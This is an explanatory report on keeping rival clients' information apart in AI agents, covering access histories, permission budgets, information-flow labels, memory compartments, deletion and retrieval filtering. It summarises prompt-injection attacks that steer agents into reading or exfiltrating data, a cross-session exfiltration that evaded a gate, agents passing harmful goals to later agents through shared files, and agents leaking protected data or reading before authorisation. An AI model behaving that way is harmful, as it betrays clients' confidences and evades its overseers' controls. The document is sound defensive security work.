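The Rule of Two resembles the Chinese Wall, but it protects against an outsider hijacking the agent, not against conflicts of interest. Suppose the agent reads both oil companies' bids, opens nothing untrusted and cannot change records or contact anyone outside. It satisfies the Rule of Two, but it can still use Oil Company A's figure to advise Ben. Conversely, an agent that reads Oil Company A's files, looks at a public web page and emails its findings to Oil Company A has all three properties but no conflict of interest. The firm therefore needs both rules. Human approval can lift the Rule of Two, but Brewer and Nash's axioms contain no such provision.

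### When permission ends but the information stays

Security teams like to give software short-lived permissions because they limit what an attacker can use. These permissions work less well for enforcing a wall, because an agent that has read the bid file still has the bid in its context after it loses access to the file.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a scheme that deals with this. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows more for limited periods, up to a maximum that its owner sets. The loans draw on a budget that refills over time, and the agent sees the price of each option before choosing a plan. Some combinations of properties, such as the three in the Rule of Two, are forbidden at any price. As a session approaches one, the price of everything it has borrowed rises by the factor

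$$s = \frac{1}{1 - \varphi}$$

where $\varphi$ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three properties the factor is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third outright.

The properties are "sticky", so when a loan expires, the agent loses the permission but the session keeps the property that came with it. The access history in the 1989 model is permanent in the same way. Sub-agents share their parent's properties. The agent can't clear its properties by requesting a new session, because sessions begin only when the owner starts a task.

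In the worked example, an injected instruction makes a coding agent read eight private repositories. The budget runs out and the agent loses access to them. About 15 minutes later, it tries to publish to a public repository, and the system refuses because the session still counts as holding private data. The example comes from a short simulation with parameters chosen to make the behaviour visible. The scheme is a proposal, and nobody has measured whether agents would respond to the prices or how much legitimate work the rules would block.

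Parkinson and colleagues' elastic scheme is stricter than Meta's rule on one point. Meta lets a session browse the internet and then open private data after a one-way switch that disables outside communication. The elastic scheme would refuse the private data, because it treats the session as able to communicate even after the agent gives up that ability. Meta's version seems right, since a message sent before the agent opened a file can't contain what was in it, and the agent can't send anything after the switch. It makes sense to keep restricting a session for information it has read, because that information stays in the context.

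The scheme could also enforce a Chinese Wall. The firm would give each client's files their own property and forbid combining Oil Company A's with Oil Company B's. Like Brewer and Nash, Parkinson and colleagues need to allow some legitimate work that the rules would block, such as moving private code into a public repository. They suggest either a one-off exception approved by the owner or a trusted process that passes a sanitised version to a separate session.

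### Sensitivity levels cannot separate two rivals

A wall would be easier to set up if it could use the sensitivity labels that many organisations already put on their data. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, which is built on such labels. Every tool has a policy that states, among other things, the highest sensitivity level of the data the tool handles (public, internal, confidential or restricted) and whether the tool sends data outside the organisation.

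Before a session starts, the compositor combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested, taking the strictest value of each setting. It can do this in two modes. Clearance mode requires every tool to be cleared for the most sensitive data in the set. Taint mode drops that requirement and lets tools of different levels work together, but still keeps anything above public away from tools that send data out. During the session, the system tracks the data that the agent actually opens. If the session's level is $C_s$ and the agent opens something at level $C_r$, then

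$$C_s \leftarrow \max(C_s, C_r)$$

The level never falls. If the agent opens salary records that may not leave the company and then tries to upload data to the cloud, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.

Schneider and colleagues applied the first stage to a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies, which gives 120 pairs of policies. Clearance mode blocked 79.2% of the pairs and taint mode blocked 42.5%. For sets of three policies, the figures were 95.5% and 60.5%. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs were blocked because the two policies had different levels, and the policy for sending email was incompatible with every other policy. These percentages are shares of policy combinations, not of attacks stopped or tasks completed, and another catalogue would produce different ones. Schneider and colleagues demonstrated the second stage on three scenarios.

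Sensitivity levels can keep data inside an organisation. In Muruaga's simulation of a simple level tracker, only 1.7% of InjecAgent's data thefts got through. But levels don't help enforce the wall. Both oil companies' bids are confidential, so an agent that reads one and then the other stays at the confidential level, and neither mode blocks the second read. Schneider and colleagues adapted their ordered levels from Bell-LaPadula but left out the categories that could distinguish one company from another.

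### Labels that list the permitted readers

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and computes a label for everything derived from them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents. One of their labels lists the people who may read a piece of data, and a text that draws on two sources gets only the readers that both have in common. Suppose Ann and her colleague Dina may read Oil Company A's files, while Ann and Ben may read Bank A's. A memo that draws on both has the label

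$$\{\text{Ann}, \text{Dina}\} \cap \{\text{Ann}, \text{Ben}\} = \{\text{Ann}\}$$

So if the agent puts Oil Company A's bid into a Bank A memo, Ben can't open it. Sharifi's tracking scheme gives the same result for human users. If nobody is allowed to read both Oil Company A's files and Oil Company B's, a text that combines them has an empty label, and the agent may not send it to anyone.

Nobody can reliably tell which part of a context influenced a model's output, so the software assumes that all of it did. In the simplest version, the context has one label that combines the labels of everything in it, and every request the model makes inherits that label. Before the agent sends anything, the gate checks that the label allows every recipient. A second kind of label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a context containing untrusted text can't trigger consequential actions such as payments.

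With this version, a single untrusted email can disable the agent for the rest of the session. Costa and colleagues therefore built FIDES, which stores untrusted content outside the context and shows the model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The model can pass the name to a tool without seeing the text. If the model needs information from the text, a second model with no tools can read the text and return an answer, which is also hidden behind a name unless the agent opens it. The system can limit that answer to a yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction.

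With the policy checks on, no AgentDojo injection succeeded against any version of the agent, after Costa and colleagues manually excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Without the checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed without an attack.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
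|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks provide the security, and hiding the data recovers some of the lost usefulness. In the travel tasks FIDES did worse than the basic agent, partly because GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden data. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's score on these tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so the loss of usefulness probably depends a good deal on the model. Costa and colleagues tested hiding data only when it was untrusted, whereas a wall would need to hide data because it is confidential.

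Reader lists leave two more gaps in the wall. By default, the gate checks tool calls but not the agent's final answer to its user, so an agent that had read both bids could tell Ben what they contain. Costa and colleagues' framework can check answers too, but the advisory firm would have to turn those checks on. The lists also don't record which files each person has opened. A new analyst who is free to choose either oil company appears on both lists, so she could read a document that combines the two bids. Once she opens one company's file, the firm has to remove her from the reader lists for the other company's files and anything derived from them.

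The guarantee also covers only direct flows of information. Suppose the agent reads Oil Company A's bid and, because the figure is high, books a meeting about financing with Bank A. The invitation needn't contain anything from the file, but someone who knows how the agent works could infer that the bid is large. To prevent this, the system would have to block nearly every visible action once the agent had read anything secret. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive. It would bring back much of the burden of the 1989 write rule.

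### What happens when the session ends

Of these designs, reader labels and forbidden pairs come closest to enforcing a wall between clients within a session, but none of the published tests gave an agent files from two rival clients. The designs also depend on the session being self-contained.

Muruaga's threat model assumes that an attacker can't act across sessions. In attacks he designed against his own system, the gate stopped 23 of the 24 variants that aimed at a forbidden outcome. The other variant read the data in one session and sent it in another. Each session had a clean history, so the gate allowed both steps. Muruaga lists tracking across sessions as future work.

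Parkinson and colleagues' sticky properties disappear when the session ends, which is safe only if the system discards the context, the memory and any caches at the same time. They acknowledge that the properties also can't follow data the agent has passed to an unrelated party. Meta's rule also depends on the old state being discarded, since it treats a new session as one with a fresh context.

An agent with persistent memory can carry information from one session to the next. Ann's session can save a note about the $400 million bid. If Ben's next session loads that note, the gate will find nothing about Oil Company A in the access history of Ben's session.

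## What happens to the wall when memory outlasts the session?

The $400 million figure can also pass from Ann's session to Ben's through a client they both serve, with every step looking permitted. Ann still advises Oil Company A and Bank A, and Ben advises Oil Company B and Bank A. The gate checks each file the agent opens and records it in the user's row and the session's row. The memory tool runs outside the gate, so the agent can save and load notes unchecked.

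### Three sessions and one bid

On Monday, Ann asks the agent to review Oil Company A's plans for the offshore licence. The agent opens the bid file, and the gate marks it in both rows. At the end of the task, the agent saves a note that the client expects to bid about $400 million, and the software discards the context.

On Tuesday, Ann asks for a memo on Bank A's lending to the oil industry. The agent opens the bank's loan records, and its memory tool loads Monday's note because the note and the task both concern oil. The agent writes in the memo that the bank should prepare to finance a $400 million bid. The session's row lists only Bank A, so the write rule lets the agent save the memo in the bank's files. The agent also saves a summary of the memo as a second note.

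On Wednesday, Ben asks how much Oil Company B should offer for the licence. The agent opens Oil Company B's files, the memory tool loads Tuesday's summary, and the agent recommends a bid just above $400 million.

| Session | Files in the session's row | What the memory tool added |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, Ann | Oil Company A | Nothing |
| Tuesday, Ann | Bank A | Oil Company A's bid, from Monday's note |
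| Wednesday, Ben | Oil Company B | Oil Company A's bid, from Tuesday's summary |

No user's or session's row in the access history contains both oil companies, so an auditor who checked the matrix against theorem 2 would find no violation. In the original version of this leak, Ann had to copy the bid into the bank's memo, but here nobody decided to pass anything on. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of leak "unintentional cross-user contamination".

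The history is missing two events. When the agent saved Monday's note, it created a new object from Oil Company A's information, so the note needed Oil Company A's label and the write rule should have been applied to the save. When the agent loaded the note on Tuesday, it read Oil Company A's information again, and the gate should have recorded that read.

Suppose the firm moves the memory tool behind the gate. Monday's session has read only Oil Company A's files, so it may save the note with them. On Tuesday, Ann may load the note, but her session then holds unsanitised information from two clients, so the write rule prevents it from saving the memo or the summary. On Wednesday, Ben's session has no summary to load, and the gate blocks it from loading Monday's note.

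The 1989 rules can therefore cover memory, but under them Ann doesn't get her memo. Write revocation is also harder to avoid with an agent. A human analyst chooses to open a second client's file, whereas memory tools commonly pick notes by their similarity to the task. One unintended match can make a session lose its right to write, even if Ann never asked for anything about Oil Company A.

### A separate memory for each client

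The firm can prevent stray matches by keeping each client's data, memory and tools in a compartment that only sessions working for that client can reach. Ann's Tuesday session would then search only Bank A's notes, so it would never load the bid and could still write for the bank.

There is some evidence that this works between users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes MemLeak, an experiment by Mudgal and colleagues that stored synthetic users' memories in one pool. Searches of the pool returned other users' entries. Splitting the store, filtering entries by owner, and checking the owner of each search result each prevented this on its own.

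Splitting the store is the most robust of the three, because a filter protects only the searches that apply it. The memory service Mem0 uses filters. It keeps all memories in the same physical storage and separates them by user, agent, session and application (*Isolated but Exposed*, 2026). Another system, AgentMemory, failed tests of isolation between users in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026). According to a later issue report, a shared search function had left out the filter on agents.

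Sorting memories by topic without blocking any of them is weaker still, because a wall has to refuse access and sorting only reduces leakage. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* reports that arranging the same memories into fixed domains reduced leakage between domains in six of the seven models tested. Domains that the system chose dynamically reduced it in all seven.

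Today's assistants draw their main boundary around the user's account. *Isolated but Exposed* reports that ChatGPT and Claude keep memories private to the account, and that ChatGPT's business workspaces add a boundary around the organisation. Neither boundary matches the wall. If Ann and Ben have separate accounts, Ben's session can't load Ann's notes, but Ann's account covers both of her clients. The assistant can still use Monday's note when it writes Tuesday's memo, which is stored in bank files that Ben may open. To prevent this, the assistant would need a separate memory for each project, and the firm would have to confine each project to one client. The firm would also need an access history to keep Ann from joining a project for Oil Company B.

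With a shared memory and no compartments, secrecy depends largely on the model's discretion. *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 91 long simulated histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. An average of about 13 people wrote to each memory. At 2,218 points, the testers asked a question on behalf of one of these people and gave the model that person's identity and the relevant access policy. Some questions were legitimate, some asked for information the person wasn't allowed to have, and some asked for information that somebody had told the agent to forget.

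The table shows GPT-5.4's results on the office histories, in percent. An access failure means the agent leaked protected information or did not refuse or redact as it should have.

| | Correct, complete answers to legitimate questions | Access failures | Deletion failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 |
| Plain retrieval from memory | 74.0 | 29.8 | 9.5 |
| Retrieval with access policy | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 |
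| Mem0 | 40.3 | 16.4 | 14.4 |

In the office, adding the policy to retrieval reduced leaks without reducing useful answers. In the hospital, it reduced access failures from 25.0% to 10.9%, but correct answers to legitimate questions fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. None of the methods that Ren and colleagues tried combined useful answers with discretion and reliable forgetting. We can't tell from the test how well a hard partition would work, and some of the cases would be difficult to partition. For instance, a patient's relative might be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the test results mentioned in the same conversation.

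The main drawback of compartments at the advisory firm is that the agent can't carry useful experience from one client to another. While working for Oil Company A, the agent may learn that the licensing authority rejects bids without a decommissioning plan. This lesson is useful to every oil client and reveals nothing about Oil Company A, but it stays in that company's memory. It belongs in the sanitised dataset, where the session can't write. The firm therefore needs a trusted process, like the one Parkinson and colleagues suggest, to check and release such lessons.

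### Labels that summaries inherit

Compartments also don't suit work that draws on two clients. A note that compares Oil Company A with Bank A belongs in neither compartment, and the 1989 model has no label for it. The repair is to let a label name several companies, as Sandhu's labels do. If $C$ is everything in the context when the agent writes note $m$, and $D(o)$ is the set of clients whose information object $o$ contains, then

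$$D(m) = \bigcup_{o \in C} D(o)$$

Monday's note gets the label {Oil Company A}. Tuesday's memo and its summary both get {Oil Company A, Bank A}, so the agent can save them with labels that accurately reflect their contents. On Wednesday, the gate blocks Ben's session from reading the summary because Oil Company A conflicts with Oil Company B. As in Sharifi's scheme, Ann keeps her memo and Ben can't read it.

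A note must keep its label, since the text alone may not reveal where it came from. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory that several agents share, records each entry's owner and visibility, along with references to its sources and parent entries. A search that ranks entries by content alone can't detect that someone has revoked a parent entry or marked it as private.

Sangaraju and Vissa (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, measured what happens without such references. In their example, a company's finance agent combines customers' incomes with their purchases and stores a list of high-value customers. The marketing agent isn't allowed to read incomes. The list contains no incomes, however, so a memory that checks only the content of an entry will hand it over. Their system therefore stores with each result $a$ the tables, columns and filters that produced it. A department $d$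 can retrieve the result only if

$$S(a) \subseteq P(d)$$

where $S(a)$ is the set of sensitive columns used to compute the result and $P(d)$ is the set of columns the department may read.

Sangaraju and Vissa proved that the lineage check blocks every result derived from a forbidden column if the stored record is complete. They then simulated departments sharing a memory, using two database layouts. When the memory checked only content, the leak rates were 18.8% and 25.5%. With the lineage check they were zero, as the proof implies. The share of requests that the memory could answer fell from 95.8% to 82.6% in one layout and 81.5% in the other, and the agents had to run new queries for the rest. The leak rates depend on the mix of requests in the simulation, so they don't predict a real firm's leak rates.

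The proof depends on how complete the records are. When the system recorded half of the columns, the leak rate in the first layout was 16.3%, only slightly below the rate with no lineage check. Leaks stopped once the records were 75% complete in one layout and 90% in the other. Database queries are easier to record completely, because ordinary software can read a query and list its columns. Sangaraju and Vissa used such software with a real agent and found no leaks in nine exchanges between departments.

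When a language model writes a note in prose, there is no query to inspect, so it is safest to assume that everything in the context influenced the note, as Costa and colleagues do within a session. Labels then spread to notes that don't need them. If Ann mentions on Monday that she likes short memos, the note about her preference is labeled as Oil Company A's information. If the record of sources is missing, the safe default is to treat the note as conflicting with everything.

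Even a complete record of named sources can miss information stored under another name. Sangaraju and Vissa give the example of a risk score computed from incomes and stored in its own column. Unless the record links the score to incomes, the gate will let the score through. They consider this the most important gap for practical use.

### Keeping the history with the notes

The check $S(a) \subseteq P(d)$ uses a fixed list of permissions, so, like Costa and colleagues' reader lists, it also needs an access history. Suppose a new analyst who has opened no files loads Tuesday's summary. The read rule allows this, but he has now learned Oil Company A's bid. The gate must add both clients on the summary's label to his row and the session's row, as if he had opened their files, and later refuse him access to Oil Company B's files.

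This is a reason to keep the access history with the memory store, where the gate can look up a note's label and update the rows whenever the note enters a context. A system that logs only file access will still let the analyst advise either oil company. The drawback is that he could lose access to Oil Company B because of a note he didn't ask for, so the gate should ask him before admitting the first note from any new client.

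Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, has many of the parts this needs. *AIM* (2026) says it has separate private and shared stores. According to Sangaraju and Vissa, it also records which agents contributed to each piece of memory, which resources they used and when, and it can check those records against permissions that change over time. They object that it doesn't track individual columns, but a Chinese Wall doesn't need that detail because the conflict is between whole companies.

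### When one note mixes two clients

Memory systems also summarise and merge old entries to keep the store manageable. *Remembering More, Risking More*, by Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, describes an office assistant that handled two emails it was authorised to read, one giving Employee A £15,000 in severance pay and the other giving Employee B £25,000. Its memory reduced them to one statement that European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000. When Employee C asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

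A similar merge at the advisory firm could produce the note "oil clients plan to bid $400–430 million". The note names no company, but anyone who knows Oil Company A's bid can work out Oil Company B's. It should be labelled with both companies, so nobody may read it. The process that wrote it also broke the read rule by opening notes from two rivals. An overnight clean-up job is easy to overlook as a subject because no user is waiting for its answer. It needs its own row in the access history, and the gate should stop it before it opens the second rival's notes.

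Notes may combine information from clients that don't compete, but every such merge leaves fewer people able to use the note. Of the three analysts, only Ann could load a note that combines Oil Company A's information with Bank A's, because Dina has no access to the bank's files and Ben works for Oil Company B. The firm would therefore do better to merge notes only within a client's compartment.

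Notes from different sessions can also disclose something together that no single note contains, once they are loaded into the same context. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) examines this problem. Removing the shared cues that connected the records reduced disclosure in three of the memory set-ups tested. The wall handles this as long as the notes have labels, because the gate adds up the labels of everything the session loads. It doesn't help with notes that the firm has released as sanitised, because they have no client label.

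### Longer memories and changed teams

The risk also depends on how much the agent has stored. This effect is hard to measure by watching an agent over time, because its work changes too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an assistant on the emails of one employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations rose as the crisis approached, but they also rose for an agent without memory.

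They therefore kept the questions fixed and varied only the memory. They gave an agent the first 200 interactions, then the first 400 and so on, and asked it the same 40 questions each time. They counted a violation only if the agent's answer was unsafe, an agent without memory answered the same question safely, and the unsafe content came from a stored entry. The tests covered eight types of memory and used the Enron emails and simulated records from a medical practice and a university registrar.

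Violations generally became more common as the memory grew. On the simulated records, memory types that kept entries for a long time and searched them broadly reached rates of about 30% to 50%, while a memory limited to recent entries mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the order of the interactions didn't remove the upward trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its sequence. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates are far higher than an office should expect in everyday use. The rates also include mistakes that don't breach a wall, such as relying on outdated information.

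Teams can also change while an agent still has old notes and half-finished jobs, as when an analyst leaves an account or two clients merge. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that take part in several communities. Each community had its own conversations, but the agent kept one private memory and one workspace throughout. Just before the test in 96 of the 208 scenarios, people joined or left, roles changed, communities merged or split, or a sharing arrangement began or ended.

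Across 13 combinations of agent software and model, the researchers classified 795 failures that followed such a change. In 29.9% of them, the agent carried on with earlier memories, jobs or transactions as though nothing had changed. In 25.5%, it treated a wider collaboration as permission to share everything, and in 25.2%, it trusted restricted material because the source was familiar. In the remaining 19.4%, it kept using a withdrawn permission. Many scenarios included deliberate attacks, so these shares describe how the agents failed under pressure, not how often they fail in ordinary work.

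The software around the model made a large difference. With the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, one agent program disclosed protected information in 52.9% of all trials and another in 76.9%. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, an instruction to respect community boundaries reduced disclosures from 82.7% to 58.7% in the first program but left them at 96.2% in the second. When the advisory firm takes Ann off Oil Company A's account, the gate should therefore also recheck every pending job and every note that a job plans to use.

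### Deleting a client's information

When a client leaves, the firm may want the agent to forget the client's information. But deleting Monday's note would still leave the bid in Tuesday's memo and summary.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted random codes in records of past chats, let a memory system summarise the chats, and then deleted the codes in several ways. They tested deletion on 50 chat histories with each of two models. When the memory held summaries of key facts, deleting only the original text left the code recoverable in 21% of cases with one model and 22% with the other. The rates without any deletion were 21% and 20%, so deleting the original had essentially no effect on the copy in the summary. Recovery fell to zero when they rewrote the summary from cleaned text, removed it, or blacked out the code in every copy.

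The figure of about 20% mostly reflects how often the summaries kept the code. A random string adds little to a summary, but the size of a bid is the main point of a bid file, so the share would probably be higher for the advisory firm. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite extreme, a summary that copied the original records word for word. After the original was deleted, a single direct question recovered the secret in 68% of cases in one set of 200 and 64% in another. Agents that had not received the secret never produced it.

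An agent can disclose a secret that survives only in pieces. In a second experiment, Saleh and colleagues stored the three parts of a code in separate notes, along with the rule for joining them. Three small open models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, no model recovered the whole code, but they still disclosed the other two parts in most cases. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the deleted secret again didn't help, because the information was already in the memory.

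In both experiments, recovery fell to zero when the system also removed every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. Saleh and colleagues had a complete record of which summary came from which source. They warn that the result doesn't cover paraphrased secrets or incomplete records of this kind, which a real memory will contain.

Thorough deletion can also destroy much other information. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system by Ameur and colleagues that makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, the experimenters deleted 1% of the messages. When each memory summarised a whole session, doing so erased 73.0% of the memories, and the agent's question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When each memory covered only four messages, the deletion erased 3.8% of them, and the score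 fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Short notes that each concern one client are therefore easier to delete as well as to label.

### When may an agent start with a clean history?

Ann's row has to be permanent because the firm can't make her forget a bid. An agent can lose what it has read, so the firm should keep two records for it. The first is a permanent log for auditors. The second decides requests, and lists only the clients whose information can still reach the agent:

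$$H(a) = \bigcup_{o \in K(a)} D(o)$$

Here $K(a)$ is everything that agent $a$ can still draw on, including its context, the notes it can load, its caches and its working files. The firm may remove Oil Company A from $H(a)$ when nothing left in $K(a)$ contains that company's information. An agent with an empty context and no memory is like a new analyst whose row is blank.

Closing a session meets this condition only if the agent keeps nothing else. Deleting Monday's note doesn't meet it while the agent can still load Tuesday's summary. Switching off the memory tool may not meet it either, because ordinary files can also carry information between sessions. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Das and colleagues in which some agents with harmful goals passed those goals on to later agents through shared files when the dedicated memory was off. If the firm has trained the model on the notes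 and files, resetting them doesn't help, because the information is then in the weights.

Restoring a backup can undo a reset. Suppose the firm deletes everything derived from Oil Company A on Thursday and clears the agent's history. On Friday the server fails, and an engineer restores Tuesday's copy of the memory. The agent has the bid again, but its history is blank. For this case, the survey by Lin and colleagues proposes that all deletions and access changes made since the copy must be reapplied before the restored memory is used. If the firm can't apply that rule, it should restore the old history along with the old memory.

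Resetting the agent doesn't clear the rows of the people who used it, so the gate still blocks Ann from Oil Company B's files, whichever agent she uses. The memo in Bank A's files also keeps its label. If the agent opens the memo after the reset, Oil Company A goes back on the agent's list.

The firm can test a reset with the comparison that Saleh and colleagues used, by putting the same questions to the reset agent and to one that never received the information. A difference in their answers would prove that some of the information had survived. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the reset worked, because another question might still reveal the bid. Building a new agent from files that never contained Oil Company A's information is safer than cleaning a used one, which relies on the record of copies being complete.

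For everyday work, the firm rarely needs to delete anything. It can close the Oil Company A session and open a new one that can reach only Bank A's compartment. The new session's list contains Bank A alone, and Ann and Dina can still use Oil Company A's notes. This works only if the gate controls every route into the session, including files, caches and overnight jobs.

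## What changes when an agent retrieves from a shared document store?

The advisory firm keeps all its clients' documents in one search index. An analyst who opens a folder can see which client it belongs to, but when Ben's session searches the index, the software picks the passages that most resemble his question, and these may come from any client's files.

### From a file to the context

Before an agent can search Oil Company A's bid file, the software splits the file into passages, usually a few hundred words long. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. An index stores the vectors with the text.

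When Ben asks what a winning bid might look like, the embedding model turns the agent's search query into a vector $q$ as well. The index compares $q$ with the stored vectors, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q, v) = \frac{q \cdot v}{\|q\|\,\|v\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The search returns the passages with the highest scores, often five or ten, and the software copies their text into the context beside Ben's question. Some systems run a second model to reorder the results before copying the text.

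Nothing in the formula refers to clients. Oil Company A and Oil Company B want the same licence, so A's plans for it match Ben's question about as well as B's own. Because rivals write about the same subjects, a similarity search is especially likely to cross the walls between them, which are the walls that matter most.

*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested retrieval from a store of 300 documents shared by three imaginary departments. When a user deliberately probed for another department's material, an unrestricted search returned some of it in 98% to 100% of attempts. In a second test, which used artificial vectors that made the departments' texts nearly interchangeable, 52% of queries leaked another department's material.

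### Six places to check

The firm can check the wall at six points between the original file and the agent's answer.

| Where | What the gate checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whether the user may open the original file | Copies already in the index |
| Index | Which client's partition holds the passage | Misfiled documents |
| Before the search | Whether the passage's label allows this user | Wrong or outdated labels |
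| After the search | Whether the user may read each result | Exposure to a model that ran before the check |
| Context | Which clients the assembled text comes from | Text that has lost its label |
| Output | Whether the answer contains protected text | Paraphrases, and messages between agents |

Permissions on the original file do little to protect its contents once the index holds a copy. If the firm takes Ann off Oil Company A's account, it also has to update the permissions in the index. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such a change means updating every passage when each one carries its own access attributes. Deletion can also be incomplete. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, describes work by Chakraborttii and colleagues in which vectors marked as deleted stayed in the index until somebody rebuilt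 it, and an attacker could still decode them into text.

As with the agent's notes, a separate index for each client gives the strongest separation, but it duplicates shared passages. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out that a passage shared by ten roles takes up ten times the storage. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes other designs that keep one index but transform the vectors so that queries and documents match only if they fall under the same policy.

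The firm can also keep one ordinary index and have the database apply the labels as it searches, so that prompt injection can't make it return a passage the filter excludes. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Budigi and Sirigiri in which this kind of control cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Arceo and Narsing's gate also stopped every leak, including in all 90 attempts at prompt injection, and added about 19 milliseconds to a search.

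All these results depend on correct labels. If someone saves Oil Company A's bid in Oil Company B's folder, the file gets Oil Company B's label and Ben's session can load it. A language model could look for misfiled text, but models alone are unreliable at controlling access. Liu and colleagues report that *ARBITER* (2025), which uses language models to filter by the user's role, reached 85% accuracy on 389 queries and did slightly worse than a simple fixed filter.

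Many systems search first and check permissions afterwards. The documentation for OpenFGA, an open-source permissions project, calls this the most common approach. It works well when the search returns a manageable number of candidates, but it can leave the agent with almost nothing to read. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many passages as they needed and then discarded the forbidden ones. With 100 passages in the store, the search found all five of the best permitted passages. With 1,000 it found 10% of them, and with 50,000 it found 0.2%, because other departments' passages had filled the list.

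Studies also disagree about whether filtering after the search is safe. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with it, while Liu and colleagues cite a test by Namboothiri in which it exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The two tests probably measured exposure at different points. According to *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), Namboothiri argues that the permission check must come before any learned component. A model that reorders the results before the filter runs has already processed the forbidden passages, even if none reaches the agent. The advisory firm should therefore filter during the search and treat a later filter as a backup.

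The software has its last chance to keep a passage from the model when it assembles the context. A check there also covers text that arrived without a search, such as the agent's own notes or a cached answer. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* evaluates systems by examining the exact context of each call to the model instead of the model's answer.

The agent shouldn't decide for itself whether it may read a document. On tasks in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) that required authorisation before reading, GPT-6.2 Astra, a current model, read material too early in 13.9% of runs. A checklist reduced this to zero on the same tasks, but it still relied on the model to follow it.

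### A breach that no human sees

The agent might retrieve a passage from Oil Company A's bid file during Ben's session and never mention it in its answer. The firm should still record a breach, even though nobody there has read anything they shouldn't have, because the passage could change the agent's advice. The agent might recommend a bid of $410 million instead of $380 million, and Ben would pass that advice on in good faith.

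A reader may not be able to tell from an agent's answer whether a retrieved passage influenced it. Arceo and Narsing therefore assume that a model may leak anything it receives, and require isolation before the software builds the context. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering can't fully remove the risk once raw documents are in the context. The access history in the 1989 Chinese Wall model also counts every file an analyst has opened, whether or not she used it.

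If the gate detects the passage before the agent has answered, saved a note or used another tool, the firm can discard the context. If the gate detects it later, the firm has to find everything the agent produced from the passage. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) requires any adequate design to support this kind of tracing, including for results passed to other agents.

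### What an output check misses

A firm might prefer to let the agent read freely and inspect only its final answers. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how much leakage this would miss. They wrote 1,000 scenarios set in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed about three. One agent coordinated the task and passed work to another. The researchers counted a leak whenever a field that the task didn't need appeared in a message between the agents, in their shared memory or in the final output.

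Across 4,979 runs with five models, messages between agents leaked in 68.8% of runs, shared memory in 46.7%, and final outputs in 27.2%. In 41.7% of all runs, the final output was clean but something inside the system had leaked. Only 68.9% of runs leaked anywhere, so an output check would have missed about 60% of the runs with leaks. The paper understates this by saying that output checks miss 41.7% of violations, when that figure is a share of all runs.

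In a smaller set of scenarios without attacks, filtering the final outputs cut leaks in them from 48% to 1%, but leaks through internal channels stayed at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that also filtered messages and memory. In 120 scenarios it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

These figures measure oversharing, and most of the leaks wouldn't breach a Chinese Wall. If two agents both work for Oil Company A, a message between them can contain the whole bid file without harming anyone. The tests also used only two agents and old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But all five models leaked more in messages than in final outputs, and a sub-agent's summary is one way two rivals' secrets can end up in the same context.

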